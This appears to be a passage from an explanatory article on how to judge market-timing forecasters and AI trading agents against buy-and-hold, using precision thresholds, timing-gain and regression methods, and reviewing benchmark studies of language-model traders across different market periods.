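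Trading costs raise the required precision. An isolated down call needs a sale and a repurchase, so with a cost of k per trade the threshold becomes (u + 2k) / (u + v). The table uses the costs charged by SHARP and F²Agent. If none of Model A's 30 down calls fall on consecutive days, it trades about 60 times in the year. Model B trades about 120 times if its calls come in random order. The table leaves out the first purchase, which costs all three investors the same.

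| Cost per trade | Precision needed for an isolated down call | Buy-and-hold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | +50% | +48.5% | +45% |
| 0.05% | 60% | +50% | +45.5% | +39% |
| 0.3% | 93% | +50% | +30.5% | +9% |

At 0.3% per trade, almost no daily forecaster could make a profit from single-day exits. A model that makes its down calls in long runs needs far less precision, because the cost of the two trades is spread over many days. Interest on cash helps the timer only slightly at a daily horizon. At 4% a year, it lowers the precision threshold without trading costs from 53.3% to 52.3%.

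### The same models in a falling market

In the reverse case, the market rises on 100 days and falls on 150, with the same average moves. If both models keep the same recalls, Model A holds stocks on 90 rising days and about 128 falling days, and Model B holds them on about 67 rising and 75 falling days.

| | 150 up days, 100 down days | 100 up days, 150 down days |
|---|---|---|
| Buy-and-hold | +50% | −25% |
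| Model A | +48.5% | −17% |
| Model B | +45% | +1% |

In the falling year, both models beat buy-and-hold, Model B by 26 points, although their ability to recognise rises and falls has not changed. Each model is 1.5 times as likely to call "down" before a fall as before a rise, so a down call multiplies the odds of a fall by 1.5. In the rising year, the odds go from 100:150 to 150:150, a precision of 50%. In the falling year, they go from 150:100 to 225:100, a precision of 69%, well above the 53% threshold.

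By the same calculation, the models would break even if the market fell on about 108 of the 250 days. In such a year, buy-and-hold would return about 38%, so forecasters this good would lose to it only in exceptionally strong years. Real forecasters have a much smaller margin over buy-and-hold. If the market rises on 52% of days, and its rises and falls are equally large, a forecaster that correctly calls 52% of rises and 52% of falls is right on exactly half of its down calls. It therefore only ties with buy-and-hold before costs.

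### How accurate market timers have had to be

Sharpe's 1975 study estimated how often a manager who chose between stocks and cash each year would have to be right, assuming the same accuracy in good years as in bad ones. The manager needed to be right 83% of the time to beat buy-and-hold, but 74% was enough to beat a fixed mix of stocks and cash with about the same volatility as the manager's portfolio. The mix is easier to beat because it also gives up some of the stock market's return by holding cash.

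People often quote the 74% as the accuracy needed to beat buy-and-hold. ETF Trends, for example, mixes the two comparisons by giving a range of 70–85% for beating "a comparable passive portfolio", then explaining the difficulty with a warning that a timer who misses either the exit from the market or the return to it will do worse than simple buy-and-hold.

The break-even condition explains why the numbers are so high. Let ρ be the share of years that the manager calls correctly, the same for good and bad years, and p the share of good years. The manager sells correctly in (1 − p)ρ of all years and wrongly in p(1 − ρ). The avoided losses are larger than the missed gains only if

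ρ > pu / (pu + (1 − p)v)

where u and v now measure how far stocks were ahead of cash in good years and behind it in bad ones. *The Odds of Profitable Market Timing* gives the figures for 1929 to 2018. Stocks beat cash in 69% of years, by 16.6 points on average, and trailed it in the rest by 15.1 points. The formula then gives 71%, before costs. When u and v are equal, the accuracy needed is simply p, the score of the always-up forecast. A long bull run raises p and so makes this kind of manager's task harder.

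That study also repeated Sharpe's calculation, using new data that begin and end with similar price-earnings ratios. Sharpe's main results came from 1934 to 1972, which leaves out the crash of 1929 to 1932. The study assumes a cost of 1% on each purchase or sale, and none when a short-term investment matures. It finds that the manager needs 63% accuracy to beat the mix of equal risk, both in 1929–1972 and in 1973–2018.

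According to the study, a manager must be right 71% of the time to beat buy-and-hold in the earlier period and 61% of the time in the later one. The 61% is a mistake, because the study's table for the later period subtracts the earlier period's buy-and-hold growth rate of 8.40% a year. A note in the same study gives the later rate as 10.02%. With that rate, the manager must be right about 71% of the time in the later period too.

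These figures describe a manager with average luck. The study also simulated 10,000 managers at each level of accuracy, each making 90 yearly calls. At 63% accuracy, about half of them beat the equal-risk mix. Accuracy had to reach 72% before about 95% of them did. The study cites this as support for Sharpe's conclusion that a timer must be right at least seven times out of ten.

Chua, Woodward and To (1987), in *Potential Gains from Stock Market Timing in Canada*, let the accuracy differ between bull and bear markets. In their simulations of Canadian stocks and Treasury bills, consistent gains required at least 80% accuracy in both. *The Odds of Profitable Market Timing* summarises the same simulations as requiring 80% in good years but only 60% in bad ones. In both accounts, accuracy in good years matters more. Buy-and-hold never misses a bull market, so a timer who tries to avoid bear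 markets risks missing some of those gains.

An article from the CAIA Association, a professional body for investment managers, describes an earlier study by Chua and Woodward covering 1926 to 1983. In that period, a timer who caught only half of the bull markets would have earned less than buy-and-hold, even after calling every bear market correctly. The precision formula leads to the same conclusion with the 1929–2018 figures. A timer who sells in every bad year but also in half of the good ones is right on only 47% of the sales, and would need to be right on 52% to match buy-and-hold.

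In 1989, researchers calculated that an investor could earn 5.9% a year more than buy-and-hold, with less risk, by following the best trading rules for a model that explained 9% of the variation in monthly stock returns. They used this result to challenge the idea that market timing requires superior foresight.

The disagreement is about what the investor does with a weak forecast. Sharpe's manager sells all the stocks after every "bad year" call, however unreliable it is. At 60% accuracy, and with the 1929–2018 figures, a good year still follows 60% of those calls, and the expected return on stocks after them is almost 4 points higher than on cash. An investor who knew this would keep the stocks and match buy-and-hold, or hold slightly less and accept a lower return for lower risk. Sharpe's thresholds therefore apply to all-or-nothing switching, and a forecaster below them may still have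 useful information. But the 9% in the counter-argument is generous, since the ChatGPT news measure described earlier explained less than a sixth as much, even though it was statistically significant.

### Comparing with random switching

The difficulty of beating buy-and-hold also depends heavily on the period. Bauer and Dahlquist (2001), in *Market Timing and Roulette Wheels*, measured it by calculating the result of every possible sequence of choices between large American stocks and Treasury bills. Monthly choices over a year give 2¹², or 4,096, sequences. Their score is roughly the share of these that buy-and-hold beat. For 1997, buy-and-hold ranked 3,786th from the bottom, for a score of 0.924.

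| Period | Choice | Share of random sequences that beat buy-and-hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–1974 | every quarter | about 79% |
| 1994 | every month | about 59% |
| 1995–1999 | every quarter | about 0.2% |

In the bull run of 1995–1999, only about 2,200 of the 1,048,576 possible quarterly sequences of being in or out of stocks beat holding stocks throughout. In 1994, about 591 of 1,000 managers who switched at random each month would have beaten buy-and-hold. Bauer and Dahlquist ask whether, if 650 had beaten it, all 650 should have earned a bonus. Most of them would have succeeded by chance, and nobody could tell from that one comparison which had any skill.

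The same table shows that losing to buy-and-hold in 1995–1999 is weak evidence of no skill, because almost any skilled forecaster who left the market now and then would also have trailed it. Beating buy-and-hold would have been strong evidence that a model was not timing the market by coin flips, since a coin-flipping timer spends about half the time in cash. It would be much weaker evidence of skill for a model that held stocks on 95% of days, which would need only a few lucky exits to beat it.

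From 1926 to 1999, buy-and-hold's average score before costs was 0.66 for monthly choices over one year, 0.75 for quarterly choices over five years and 0.80 for yearly choices over ten years. Stocks have usually returned more than Treasury bills, and that advantage is more reliable over longer tests, so a strategy that switches between the two at random is more likely to fall behind buy-and-hold.

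Metcalfe (2017), in *The Mathematics of Market Timing*, studied random switching between American stock and bond funds over 99 quarters from 1993 to 2017. In 100,000 simulated sequences, each quarter had a 64% chance of being in stocks, matching the share of quarters in which stocks beat bonds. The median result was almost the same as that of a constant mix of 60% stocks and 40% bonds. Because returns multiply, a few sequences made very large gains, and the most common result was below the median.

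Metcalfe concludes that market timing is more likely to lose than to win even before costs, which is a stronger claim than the simulation supports. By definition, half of the random sequences end above the median, so a random switcher has about an even chance of beating the constant mix. Costs and taxes lower those odds. A few lucky sequences raise the average result above the median, so a developer who reports only the average of many simulated strategies can make random switching look better than it usually is.

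### Missing the best days, and the worst

Fund companies often argue against market timing by showing how much an investor loses by missing a few of the best days. Chase's *4 reasons investors may benefit from staying invested* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 returned 11.3% a year over 20 years, and that missing the ten best days would have cut that annual return by more than half. The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the effect of missing the worst days. A Wealth of Common Sense's *Missing the Best & Worst Days in the Stock Market* (2026) reports both effects. One dollar invested in 1990 grew to $40, but would have grown to $8 without the 25 best days and to nearly $240 without the 25 worst.

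Results are similar in other periods. Shilling's *Market Timing* (1992) used the Dow Jones Industrial Average. *(So) What If You Miss the Market's N Best Days?* (2025), from the investment firm AQR, used the S&P 500. It reprints a 1999 paper by AQR's Clifford Asness with newer data.

| Study and period | Periods missed | Buy-and-hold, per year | Without the best | Without the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
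| Shilling, 1946–1991 | 50 months | 11.2% | 4.0% | 19.0% |
| AQR, 1970–1996 | 12 months | 12.3% | 7.2% | 18.1% |
| AQR, 1997–April 2024 | 10 days | 9.3% | 6.2% | 12.8% |

Shilling took such figures as evidence that market timing is better than buy-and-hold. Asness draws the narrower conclusion that timing is a fair gamble, worth taking only for someone with real skill after costs. The figures support Asness, because they show how much a perfect forecaster would gain and a perfectly wrong one would lose, but not which of the two a given model resembles. Asness also simulated returns from a normal distribution with the S&P 500's average and volatility. Missing the 12 best or worst months changed these returns almost as much as the real ones, so the effect doesn't depend on anything unusual about stocks.

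An ordinary market timer has almost no chance of missing only the best days. A forecaster that is out of the market on a random 12% of days, as Model A is, misses on average about one of the ten best days and one of the ten worst. The chance that it misses all ten of the best is about one in 1.6 billion. Realistic changes in holdings also affect returns much less than missing all the best days would. Asness compared a constant mix of 80% stocks and 20% bonds with one that moved to 60% or 100% stocks in the 24 most extreme months of 1970–1996. The constant mix earned 11.9% a year, compared with 13.5% for always moving the right way in those months and 10.3% for always moving the wrong way.

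The best and worst days also tend to come close together, mostly in turbulent markets. Morningstar's *You can beat the stock market by avoiding its worst days* found a median gap of seven days between one of the ten worst days and one of the ten best in the S&P 500 from 1990 to March 2026. Missing the ten best days reduced returns by 2.40% a year, and missing the ten worst raised them by 2.66%. Avoiding the worst days helped less in ten-year periods when the index did well than in those when it did badly. Shilling found that an investor who sat out both the 50 best and the 50 worst months did almost as well as one who held throughout.

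Because of this clustering, a few days can decide whether a model beats buy-and-hold. The S&P 500 fell 9.5% on 12 March 2020, rose 9.3% on 13 March, and fell 12.0% on 16 March, the next trading day. An investor who held stocks on all three days lost 13%. One who was out of the market only on the 12th lost 4%, and one who was out only on the 13th lost 20%. Moving a single down call from the 12th to the 13th changes the result by more than 16 percentage points, enough to change whether a model beats buy-and-hold over a whole year. The evaluator should therefore calculate the model's gain over buy-and-hold both with and without the ten days with the largest moves.

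## Separating timing skill from time spent in the market

Model B trailed buy-and-hold by 5 points in the example year and beat it by 26 points in the falling year, although its recalls were the same in both. A strategy's return combines what it gained by choosing which days to hold stocks with what any portfolio with that much money in stocks would have earned. In a rising market the second part is usually much larger, so ranking strategies by return mostly ranks them by how much money they kept in stocks.

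In the example year, each 10% of exposure added 5 points of return. A no-skill forecaster that held stocks on a random 97% of days would have returned 48.5% on average, the same as Model A. One that held them on a random 90% of days would have matched Model B on average.

### The timing gain

To remove the effect of exposure, an evaluator can subtract the return of a portfolio that always holds the strategy's average exposure. The remainder is the timing gain. Model B held stocks on 60% of days, so its comparison portfolio keeps 60% of its money in stocks every day and earns 60% of the market's 50% return, or 30%. As before, cash earns nothing, trading is free and daily returns add without compounding.

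| | Average exposure | Return | Return at constant exposure | Timing gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-up | 100% | +50% | +50% | 0 |
| Model A | 88% | +48.5% | +44% | +4.5 |
| Model B | 60% | +45% | +30% | +15 |

This ranking is the reverse of the ranking by return. Model B's investor still ended the year with less money than a buy-and-hold investor, so the timing gain should not replace a direct comparison of returns. The timing gain shows whether the market did better on the days the investor was in it than on the days the investor was out. Sharpe's equal-risk mix serves a similar purpose but matches volatility instead of exposure.

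If a down call means selling short, short days count as negative exposure. Model B's average exposure then drops to 20%, and its 40% return includes a timing gain of 30 points.

The gain follows from the two recalls. Suppose the strategy holds stocks on a share R of the rising days and a share F of the falling days. Then R is the recall for up, and F is 1 minus the recall for down. As before, p is the share of days that rise, and u and v are the average rise and fall. N is the number of days.

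1. The average exposure is E = pR + (1 − p)F.
2. The strategy earns N × [pRu − (1 − p)Fv].
3. The constant portfolio earns N × E × [pu − (1 − p)v].
4. The difference is N × [pu(R − E) − (1 − p)v(F − E)].
5. By the definition of E, R − E = (1 − p)(R − F) and F − E = −p(R − F).

Substituting these into the difference gives

timing gain = N × p(1 − p) × (recall up + recall down − 1) × (u + v)

In the example year, N × p(1 − p) is 60 and u + v is 1.5%. Model A's recalls add up to 1.05, so its gain is 60 × 0.05 × 1.5%, or 4.5%. Model B's recalls add up to 1.167, so its gain is 15%. The always-up forecast gains nothing in any market, which is consistent with Merton's criterion.

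Swapping p and 1 − p leaves the formula unchanged, so in the falling year the two models again gain 4.5 and 15 points. Timing adds so little return in a long bull run because the factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.24 when the market rises in 60% of periods to 0.065 at 93% and 0.02 at 98%. For moves of a given size, a forecaster with the same recalls would gain about a twelfth as much per period at 98% as at 60%.

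The formula assumes that skill does not depend on the size of the move. Model A's correct down calls came on falls of 2.0% in one version of the year and 0.2% in another. Its timing gain, calculated by subtraction, was +24 points in the first and −3 in the second, but the formula gives 4.5 for both. An evaluator who has the daily returns should therefore calculate the gain by subtraction.

That gain equals N/2 times D, the difference on which Anatolyev and Gerko's return-weighted test is based, so the test also shows whether the gain could be luck. After trading costs of 0.05% per trade, Model A's gain is 1.5 points and Model B's is 9. At 0.3% per trade, both gains are negative.

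### Beta and alpha

An evaluator who can see only a fund's returns has to estimate its exposure from how those returns move with the market's. The standard method is a regression:

portfolio return − cash return = α + β × (market return − cash return) + ε

Beta (β) is the covariance of the portfolio's return with the market's, divided by the variance of the market's return. A portfolio that always keeps 60% of its money in an index fund has a beta of 0.6, so it gains about 0.6% when the fund gains 1%. Alpha (α) is the average return left after subtracting the part that beta explains, and ε is the random remainder in each period. The 60% portfolio has an alpha of zero before costs, whether the market rises or crashes.

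If every move in the example year is of average size, the regression gives Model A a beta of 0.88 and an alpha worth 4.7 points over the year. Model B has a beta of 0.59 and an alpha worth 15.6 points. These figures are very close to the average exposures and timing gains in the table.

Alpha also depends on what the regression controls for. Small companies, fast-growing companies and recent winners have each beaten the market for long periods. A portfolio that favours one of these styles during such a period will have a positive alpha in a regression on the market alone. Researchers therefore add a factor for each style, usually the return of a portfolio that buys one kind of stock and bets against the opposite kind.

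Even then, alpha does not separate timing from stock picking. A manager who stays in the market but picks better stocks than average also earns a positive alpha. Henriksson and Merton cite a 1972 result by Michael Jensen, who showed that the standard regression cannot separate the two skills using returns alone. In 1966, Treynor and Mazuy had already added the square of the market's return to the regression. They reasoned that a good timer holds more stock when the market does well, so the line relating the fund's returns to the market's curves upwards. Only one of the 57 mutual funds they tested showed significant timing ability at the 95% level, fewer than luck alone would be expected to produce.

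### When only the returns are visible

Henriksson and Merton's version adds a term for falling markets instead:

portfolio return − cash return = α + β₁x + β₂y + ε

Here x is the market's return minus the cash return. The down-market term, y, is zero when stocks beat cash and equals the shortfall when they do not. The portfolio's exposure is then β₁ in rising periods and β₁ − β₂ in falling ones. A positive β₂ means that the manager tended to hold less stock when the market fell, and α measures stock picking alone. Over a long record, β₂ approaches

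β₂ = (recall up + recall down − 1) × (exposure after an up call − exposure after a down call)

Model B switches between 100% and 0% invested, so its β₁ is its recall for up days, 0.667, and its β₂ is 0.167. Model A has a β₁ of 0.90 and a β₂ of 0.05. In the example year the market gained 50% in total, and the losses on its falling days added up to 70%. The coefficients give a return of 0.667 × 50% + 0.167 × 70% = 45% for Model B and 0.90 × 50% + 0.05 × 70% = 48.5% for Model A. Both match the models' actual returns.

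The term y is also the payoff of a put option, a contract that pays its holder the amount by which a price ends below an agreed level. Henriksson and Merton interpret β₂ as the number of free put options that the manager's timing provides for each dollar invested. The timing is worth β₂ times the market price of one put. A one-month put on the market costs roughly 1.8% of the market's value at 16% volatility, so a manager with Model B's recalls on monthly calls would add about 0.3% of assets a month.

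A β₂ of zero does not prove a lack of skill, because the manager may have good forecasts and not act on them. With Model B's recalls, a manager who moves only between 100% and 80% in stocks has a β₂ of 0.033, which would take a very long record to detect. A fund that buys real put options gets a positive β₂ without forecasting anything, but the cost of the options lowers its alpha, so an evaluator should look at both coefficients. A fixed annual fee also lowers alpha by the amount of the fee.

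The regression shares the timing-gain formula's assumption about the size of moves. Henriksson and Merton suggest relaxing it by dividing the market's returns into several ranges, such as falls of more than 10% and falls of less than 10%, and estimating a separate exposure for each. A bull run contains few periods in the lowest range, so the estimate for that range would be poor. The regression also relies on a theory of how markets price securities, which the count test does not need. The count test is the better choice if the forecaster's calls are on record.

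### A benchmark of 91 runs

Wang applied this kind of analysis to AI trading agents in a benchmark called rta-bench-1. After every fifth market close, a language model receives a description of the market, its own portfolio and 56 large American stocks with recent headlines, and replies with orders. It can hold up to ten stocks but cannot borrow or sell short. Six models from four companies made 91 runs over three periods: the rally from 2 January to 11 November 2026, the bear market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. In the "blind" runs, the model received aliases instead of real names and dates.

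The table gives the average return of each model's blind runs.

| | 2026 rally | 2022 bear market | 2020 crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 fund (SPY) | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| All 56 stocks, equally weighted | +11.4% | −12.4% | +40.1% |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
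| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | +10.6% |
| Agents' average share in stocks | 57% | 44% | 49% |

Every model trailed the S&P 500 fund in the rally and lost less than the fund in the bear market. The agents had less than half of their money in stocks in 2022, so their smaller losses that year don't by themselves show skill at avoiding losses.

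Comparing the agents with a constant portfolio at equal exposure gives a fairer but rough estimate of timing skill, because the difference also includes the effect of stock picking. The 16 blind runs of 2026 returned 5.5% on average, while a constant 57% in SPY would have earned 6.9%. At equal exposure, the agents were about 4 points ahead of SPY in 2022 and level with it in 2020. Against the 56 stocks they chose from, they were about 1 point ahead in 2022 and 11 points behind in 2020. These comparisons slightly favor the agents, because the agents earned interest on their cash and the constant portfolios did not.

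The agents timed the 2020 crash poorly. They had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak on 19 February, 14% at its low on 23 March, and 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

Wang then regressed each run's daily returns on four factors: the market, company size, growth and momentum (recent winners minus recent losers). None of the 91 alphas was significant, but this is weak evidence about any single run. A typical alpha had a standard error of 7.2% a year, so it would have had to be about 14% or more to be significant. The average alpha over all the runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to +0.1%, so if the true average was positive, it was probably very small. In the median run, the four exposures accounted for 78% of the return.

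Chance made a large difference to single runs. Two runs of the same model over the same period, differing only in random seed, ended 5.2 points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. In one extreme case, GPT-5.6 Luna returned 1.5% in a blind 2026 run and 16.1% when Wang repeated it with the same seed on slightly different code. Its beta was 0.35 both times, so the 14.6-point gap did not come from a change in market exposure.

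Wang also tested the many separate decisions within each run. For every buy or sell, Wang replaced the stock with a random one from the same sector, kept the day and direction the same, and repeated this 1,000 times. A run with no skill would rank at the 50th percentile of its swapped versions on average, and the agents' runs averaged the 54th. Seven runs ranked above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th, while chance alone would put four or five in each group. The stocks the agents sold beat SPY by 0.32% over the next five days, so the agents tended to sell too early.

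Wang also swapped every stock in the daily portfolios while keeping the weights, and the agents' returns then ranked at the 48th percentile. Since the swapped portfolios hold as much stock on the same days, this test measures only the choice of stocks. A model that trades a single index fund has no other stock to swap in, but an evaluator can instead shift its whole sequence of calls by a random number of days, wrapping the end round to the start. This keeps the model's exposure and its streaks. The evaluator can then rank the model's real return among those of thousands of shifted versions.

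The trend-following rule, which trades when moving averages cross, made more than any single agent run in 2026 and 2020, but five of the six models beat it in 2022. It was also the best of five textbook rules, and the other four returned between −6.5% and +4.9% in 2026. Wang reports only returns for the rules, not betas or alphas, so readers can't tell how much of the trend rule's lead came from market exposure.

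Instructions in the prompt affected how much the agents invested far more than which stocks they bought. In a pilot with three models, four risk rules raised the sum of daily returns by 9.0 points. Wang attributes 4.6 of these to the average share in stocks, 3.7 to the timing of moves in and out, and 1.0 to the choice of stocks. In a second study with GPT-5.6 Luna alone, the same rules lowered the sum by 6.5 points, with timing contributing −2.2. One rule, to keep 30% in cash when the market looked risky, cut the share in stocks by 30.3 points. Because the timing contribution changed sign between the studies, it is poor evidence of timing skill.

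Other changes had a similar pattern. Runs with real names had betas 0.21 higher than blind runs on average, but no more significant alphas. GPT-5.6 Luna had nevertheless memorized a lot about 2022. Its guesses of that year's stock moves, made without any data, had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, compared with 0.25 for moves after its training cutoff. In a separate test, two models earned about as much without headlines, or with another company's headlines, as with the right ones.

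The benchmark has several limits. Wang is the only author, although the code and recorded runs are public and can be replayed. Wang's choice of the 56 stocks brings the hindsight described earlier into every period. The models range from a very small one to mid-size commercial ones, and each makes a single call per decision, without tools or long-term memory. Three markets are also few to generalize from.

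### Stronger models

Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested more capable models on live prices in *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*. They gave 200 agents, built on Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a simulated $100,000 each for seven trading days in October 2026. Together, the accounts gained 0.6% while SPY gained 1.9%, and 35 of the 200 beat SPY.

Some of the accounts held a lot of cash, so Fayaz and colleagues also compared each one with SPY held at that account's own exposure, updated every day. The average account was 1.23 points behind, and only 27 were ahead. Because the exposures match each day, this comparison leaves out any gain from moving into the market before a good day. It measures stock picking, trading within the day and the quality of the fills. An evaluator interested in timing should instead compare each account with SPY held at the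 account's average exposure.

The agents' own choices added little to their profits. The accounts made $124,340 in total, but their SPY holdings made $125,396, so everything else they held lost about $1,000. They gained $122,403 on energy stocks and lost almost as much on semiconductors. Seven days is a very short test, and the 200 accounts were far from independent. For instance, all 50 Opus agents bought the chipmaker TSMC.

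In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test on Chinese stocks, from January 2024 to April 2026. They hid names and dates from ten leading models and let them trade the companies in the CSI 300 index. Five models beat the index's 36.9% return, led by Qwen3.6-Plus with 85.3%. They then split each model's return into a part common to all the stocks, a part due to nine styles, and the rest, which they call selection alpha. The common part contributed 30 to 43 percentage points, and the styles 12 to 29.

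Selection alpha was close to zero for Claude Opus 4.7, at +0.2 points, and negative for the other nine models. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest return but a selection alpha of −14.9 points. The four models that traded the most also had the four worst selection alphas, from −38.5 to −77.8 points.

Predictions about single events can also be compared with a simple bet. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) tested agents built on five models before 598 earnings announcements. Buying before every announcement earned 0.18% per trade after costs, almost all of it in 2020. The agents mostly bought too, and none beat this strategy. After 409 sharp falls on bad news, an agent built on a Gemini model bought 96% of the fallen stocks, which is close to always predicting a rise. No agent's choices did better than buying all the fallen stocks.

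Agents that trade real money have not done better. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes two fleets of these agents, neither of which showed any skill at predicting direction. One fleet ran 3,505 accounts trading cryptocurrencies for 21 days. The other lost money and trailed a benchmark of retail traders.

### Contrary results

The largest claim of skill comes from *OOM-RL* (2026), which describes an AI system trading Chinese stocks. In its final phase, the system had a market beta of 0.83 and an alpha of 29.8% a year after adjusting for liquidity, momentum and volatility. The regression did not adjust for industries, so a portfolio concentrated in one successful industry could produce the same alpha without any other skill. The alpha also covers only the final phase. In the first phase, heavy trading caused severe losses through slippage, the gap between the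 price the system expected and the price it got.

Costs matter just as much in *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026), in which four models built formulas for ranking Chinese stocks. Portfolios based on these formulas beat the index by 6.6% to 10.1% a year in 2024–2025 before costs. A cost of 0.1% per trade reduced that margin to between −0.5% and +1.7%, because the portfolios replaced 11% to 19% of their holdings every day. The formulas may well have contained real information, although some of the returns before costs came from investment styles.

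The clearest evidence of forecasting ability comes from a test in which market exposure could not help. Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026), in *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, asked agents to rank futures contracts by their returns over the next 20 days, adjusted for volatility. A rise in the whole market does not change the order, so an agent gains nothing by being optimistic. In 98% of valid runs, forecasts correlated positively with outcomes in all four test rounds, each about a year long. When agents were given the fewest instructions, the median correlation ranged from 0.108 for Haiku 4.5 to 0.134 for Fable 5.1.

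None of the agents beat the platform company's own benchmark model, and much of the predictive power seems to have come from the 178 ready-made indicators the company supplied. Even when the agents had to use a simple equally weighted average of indicators they selected, the median correlations were between 0.105 and 0.115.

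## Choosing test periods and keeping the future out of them

Model B lost to buy-and-hold in the rising year and beat it in the falling one, so the verdict from a test in only one kind of market can depend on which kind the evaluator chose. A fair test covers rising, falling and flat periods, with separate results for each, and uses start and end dates that the evaluator fixed before seeing any results.

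Reporting rising and falling years separately matters because a combined figure depends on how many of each the test includes. Model B trails buy-and-hold by 5 points in each rising year and beats it by 26 in each falling year. Over five rising years and one falling year, it finishes about 1 point ahead in total, but with six rising years it finishes about 4 points behind. With separate results, a reader can work out the total for any mix.

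Every pair of start and end dates that an evaluator tries also counts as another attempt when correcting for data snooping. Longer tests are safer. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, cite a recommendation of at least three years of data for daily trading and 10 to 20 years or more for weekly and monthly strategies. But a test from 2023 to 2025 would meet the three-year minimum without including a losing year for the S&P 500.

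### Bull and bear markets get their names in hindsight

By a common convention, a bear market is a fall of at least 20% from a peak, and a bull market is a rise of at least 20% from a low. Nobody can apply the rule until the move has happened.

On 5 November 2026, for example, the Nasdaq Composite stood about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, November 2026). An investor could not tell that day whether a bear market had begun or a bull market had paused.

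The end date of a test can decide the result in such a month. Suppose a test began when the index was 20% below its October record, so that buy-and-hold was up 25% on the day of the record and 10% on 5 November. A model that had sold its stocks earlier in the year after gaining 15%, and then stayed in cash, would have trailed buy-and-hold by 10 points at the record and led by 5 points on 5 November.

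Li and colleagues label whole calendar years in FINSABER, their testing framework. A year is a bull year if the S&P 500 gained at least 20%, a bear year if it lost at least 20%, and a sideways year otherwise. Under this rule, 2025 was a sideways year, with a return of 17.9%. So was 2022, which Wang uses as a bear market. Between 2004 and 2024, the period FINSABER covers, only 2008 counts as a bear year, so its bear-market results come from one crash.

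Sorting periods by outcome also favours buy-and-hold. A year counts as a bull year only if stocks rose by 20% or more, so holding them is certain to look good in that group. An evaluator can instead label each period by what investors knew when it began, for example whether the index was above its average over the previous 200 days. Some periods that start in an uptrend will then end in a fall, which is the uncertainty a forecaster faces. Hindsight labels are still useful for reporting finished results, but they should not determine which dates to test.

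### How the verdict on AI trading agents changed with the period

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Travel is Cheating*, tested nine language models in a system called DeepFund. Each model had $100,000 and traded five of Berkshire Hathaway's largest holdings once a day from 17 March to 17 April 2025. The US government announced heavy tariffs during those 24 trading days, and the S&P 500 lost 6.9%. Only Grok 3 mini made money, gaining 1.1%.

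Seven of the nine models still did better than the index, mostly because they held cash. Multiplying each model's beta by the index's loss gives a rough estimate of the loss from its market exposure alone. Four models did better than that estimate and five did worse, which is about what chance would produce. The test was also only partly live because, according to the study's list, four of the models came out in April, after the trading period had begun.

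*STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models from 3 March to 30 June 2025, a period that includes the same month but continues into the recovery. The models traded the stocks of 20 large companies from the Dow Jones index over 82 trading days, and each model's result is the average of three runs. Holding all 20 stocks in equal amounts returned 0.4%. Eight models returned more, between 1.1% and 2.5%, and five returned less.

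Buy-and-hold's return of 0.4% is easy to beat. Cash at 4% a year would have earned about 1.3% in four months, more than six of the 13 models. Chen and colleagues also left out trading costs. They write in the abstract that most models struggled to beat buy-and-hold, but in the results section that most models beat it. Most models did earn a higher return, but by at most 2.1 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues then changed the test period. Every model trailed buy-and-hold in the falling market of January to April 2025 and beat it in the rising market of May to August. GPT-OSS-120B went from last place to first. Wang found the opposite, with models trailing buy-and-hold in a rally and losing less than it did in a bear market.

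The number of stocks had a similar effect. Chen and colleagues tested two models on different stock lists, and both lost about 5% with five stocks and gained about 3% with ten.

Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Agents Trade*, ran a live test called Agent Market Arena from 1 August to 30 September 2025. They combined four agent designs with five language models and let each combination trade two stocks and two cryptocurrencies, with a sell call betting on a fall. They conclude that the agents "consistently outperform simple buy & hold strategies", but their own results table does not support this. Excluding the versions that took a vote among the models, it gives these figures:

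| Asset | Buy-and-hold | Best combination | Combinations ahead of buy-and-hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | +46.9% | +40.8% | 0 of 20 |
| BioMarin | −6.9% | +23.7% | 16 of 20 |
| Bitcoin | +0.7% | +5.0% | 2 of 20 |
| Ether | +18.6% | +39.7% | 5 of 20 |

Only 23 of the 80 results beat buy-and-hold, and 16 of those came from the one asset that fell. Ten of the 23 came from one agent design whose returns were identical with all five models, so they count as two separate results.

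Qian and colleagues describe a hold call as keeping the current position, but their return formula gives it a return of zero for the day. If their code follows the formula, an agent that bought Tesla and then held it would have earned only the first day's gain.

Li and colleagues used FINSABER to retest two earlier agents, FinMem and FinAgent, first over the short period in which FinMem had originally looked good. That test covered Tesla, Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft from 6 October 2022 to 10 April 2023. FinMem's developers had reported a 61.8% gain on Tesla, but in the retest FinMem gained 19.9% with GPT-4o-mini and 5.3% with GPT-4o.

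Tesla and Amazon fell during those six months, while Netflix and Microsoft rose. Each agent ran with both models, giving four results per stock. Seven of the eight results on the falling stocks beat buy-and-hold, and none of the eight on the rising stocks did.

Li and colleagues then extended the test to 2004 through 2024. They drew stocks from the S&P 500's membership at each date, including companies that later left the stock exchange, and used four selection rules, each yielding 63 to 91 stocks. Among randomly drawn stocks, buy-and-hold returned 6.7% a year on average, FinAgent 4.5% and FinMem −0.1%. Buy-and-hold did significantly better than both agents under all three selection rules for which they report tests.

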